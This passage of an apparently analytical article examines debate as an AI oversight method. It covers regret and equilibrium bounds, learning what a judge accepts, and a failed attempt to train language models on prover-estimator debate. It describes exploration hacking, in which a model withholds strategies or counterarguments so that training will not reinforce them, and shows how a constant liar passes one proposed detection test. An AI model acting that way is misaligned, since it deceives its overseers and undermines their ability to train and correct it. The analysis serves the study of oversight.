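so average regret is of the order of √(ln *N* / *T*). For *N* = 2<sup>1000</sup>, ln *N* is only 693. Ignoring constant factors, about 7 million debates would bring average regret down to 0.01.

The new algorithm by Chen and colleagues also controls *internal regret*, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they used it. In games that aren't zero-sum, low internal regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared random signal and nobody gains by departing from its recommendation. Controlling the simpler kind of regret is enough for a zero-sum debate. Hazan said that the algorithm was not yet practical.

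The equilibrium reached this way is a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be subgame perfect. If Alice lies in ten of the first 10,000 debates and Bob misses every lie, a careful plan would have earned him 2 more in each of those ten debates. His average regret is therefore only 0.002, even though he has never caught a lie. The result also applies to an average over all versions of each debater, whereas a developer would normally use the last version.

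Chen and colleagues tested whether noise improves debate, using GPT-3.5, now a very old model, as both debaters and judge. The debates covered 100 reading comprehension questions, and only the debaters could see the passage. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. In one variant, the debaters saw the judge's probabilities with random noise added. In another, they chose their words more randomly. With both kinds of noise, the judge chose the correct answer more often than with neither (one-tailed *p* = 0.045).

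That is weak evidence, since they compared three variants and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. They also didn't update the models, so the experiment can't show where training leads.

### Learning what the judge accepts

In the repeated game above, the rules that determine the winner are fixed and the oracle can search them, but real debaters have to discover what convinces the judge. Lechner and colleagues model this as a series of questions. For each question, a proposer gives an answer and a responder attacks it. The debaters see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers.

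They measure the responder's regret differently, as the number of debates the responder lost even though the proposer's argument could have been refuted. The proposer's regret is the number of debates the proposer lost, because a proposer who knew the judge could always win. Exactly one side loses each debate, and a false answer always comes with a refutable argument, so each false answer adds one to the loser's regret. The number of false answers is therefore at most the sum of the two regrets.

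No such bound follows if the responder only minimises its worst-case number of losses. A proposer with an irrefutable argument for every question beats every responder every time, so by this standard all responders are equally good, including one who never objects.

Lechner and colleagues build an example in which this produces many false answers. The same question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer chooses between two answers and two arguments. One argument makes the judge give the true answer whatever the responder says. With the other, weaker argument, the responder's reply determines the verdict. The proposer starts with a random combination and keeps it until it loses. If the responder always concedes, a proposer who starts with the false answer and the weaker argument never loses, so it never changes. The proposer starts with that combination a quarter of the time, so on average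 at least a quarter of all answers are false. If the responder always objects, the expected number of false answers is at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

The conceding responder is the careless Bob again, and this time his carelessness also keeps Alice from finding the truth.

Low regret doesn't guarantee success either. In another example, two debaters who both minimize their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half the debates. If they instead cooperate to learn what the judge accepts, they make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of giving true answers, and a developer can't assume that an untrusted system has that goal.

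They also find that learning from debate is sensitive to wrong verdicts. For some classes of judges, debaters who would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge must make a number of mistakes proportional to *kd* if the judge errs in *k* debates. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, the error rate can approach the rate of wrong feedback. This counts against Buhl and colleagues' expectation that random errors by human judges should average out over training. The lower bound concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show that random errors will accumulate in practice, but the claim that they average out needs a separate argument.

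### Approximate equilibrium and the error rate

Training stops after a finite time, so at best the debaters end in an ε-equilibrium, where neither could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. In the 99-step game, Alice would gain only 0.018 by switching from constant lying to honesty, and Bob can do no better than guess. Constant lying is therefore a 0.02-equilibrium, even though every answer is false.

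How many false answers an ε-equilibrium allows depends on how much a lie costs. Let δ be the amount by which honesty beats lying when Bob replies as well as he can, and suppose Alice lies in a share *p* of debates. If Bob punishes her lies fully, she could gain at least *p*δ by becoming honest. If he punishes them less, he could gain at least the missing part by improving. The two possible gains therefore add up to at least *p*δ, and since neither exceeds ε,

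*p* ≤ 2ε/δ.

| | δ | Most false answers at ε = 0.02 | ε needed to keep false answers below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob can find the wrong step | 1.8 | 2.2% | 0.045 |
| Bob has to guess among 99 steps | 0.018 | 100% | 0.00045 |

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on a bound of this kind to claim that errors are rare in any approximate equilibrium. A developer would have to prove the bound for their particular protocol, and the proof is useful only if training can reach the precision it requires. For prover-estimator debate, the theory can require strategies within 1/25,600 of optimal.

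Buhl and colleagues divide their other claim, that training has reached such an equilibrium, into three parts. Efficient models that play an approximate equilibrium must exist. Training must have converged to a *local equilibrium*, where small changes to a debater's policy no longer help. This local equilibrium must also be close to a global one, where no other policy would help much.

A developer can support the second part by observing that further training brings little improvement. That doesn't establish the third, because an algorithm that learns from sampled behaviour can't reinforce what it never samples. Suppose Bob has a winning refutation but produces it, on average, once in a million attempts. After 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that he has never used it, and his results look as if he can't improve any further.

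The claim therefore needs an exploration assumption, that neither debater is missing out on substantial reward from strategies it hasn't tried. Buhl and colleagues consider the main threat to this assumption to be *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about. They also mention that training can get stuck for ordinary reasons. They write that they don't currently know how to get robust guarantees of exploration, and they call this a major gap.

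One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that would be evidence that she was not exploration hacking. The constant liar in the 99-step game would pass, because no amount of training lets Bob do better than guess. To catch the liar, a developer would also have to freeze Bob, train a new Alice, and detect a gain of 0.018, which takes thousands of debates.

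### Debate training with language models

Buhl and colleagues cite several experiments in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In one, from 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael used self-play to train language models to win debates. Buhl and colleagues add that the benefit had not so far extended to debates with little or no difference in information. Judge accuracy doesn't measure how far the debaters are from equilibrium, since they might tell the judge something useful even if both could still improve a great deal.

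In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate itself. They started the prover and the estimator as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading comprehension collection that Chen and colleagues also used, whose passages run up to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into sub-claims for the estimator to assess. In place of the human judge, stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) checked the last sub-claim several times and took the majority verdict.

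Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each claim. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, or at most 20 times, so that the prover led and the estimator followed. They also penalized the prover for moving far from the original model.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without steadily declining. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. Guan and Hou saw similar results with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

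Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory are structurally mismatched with gradient-based training, and that the failure is not merely due to scale. Their abstract adds that the agents converged to degenerate strategies or uninformative equilibria. The measurements don't support this claim of convergence, because the prover barely changed during training. Guan and Hou also remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

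Their rewards also define a different game from the one in the theory.

| | Prover-estimator theory | Guan and Hou's training |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's reward | the negative of the prover's | minus the squared error of its probabilities, −(*y* − *p*)² |
| Estimator's report | a probability for every combination of answers | a probability for each sub-claim |
| Prover's reward | depends on the estimator's errors and the checks in the protocol | also encourages correct final answers |

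In the theory, the estimator beats an obfuscated argument by indicating that exactly one sub-claim is false, which it can't always do when it gives a separate probability for each sub-claim. The squared-error reward encourages honest probabilities, but the game is no longer zero-sum, so the proofs about its equilibria don't apply. The labels were also unreliable, because the check of the last sub-claim determined the labels for the claims above it too. When that sub-claim was irrelevant, those labels could be wrong even if the check was right.

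Guan and Hou acknowledge most of the practical limits, including small models, shallow debates and the lack of tests with obfuscated arguments. They describe two trained baselines, direct answering and ordinary debate, but compare their results only with untrained models. We therefore can't tell whether prover-estimator debate was especially hard to learn, or whether any method would have been as hard with such a small model and so few updates.

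The experiment does show that a reward with the right general aim can fail to change a model's behaviour at all. In the agent-monitor experiments, by contrast, training changed the agents' behaviour a great deal. Guan and Hou propose first making the checks reliable, then making the sub-claims coherent, and then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. Only then would they train both models together and test them on obfuscated arguments. This order would help show whether a bad result came from the models failing to learn the game or from the game's equilibrium.
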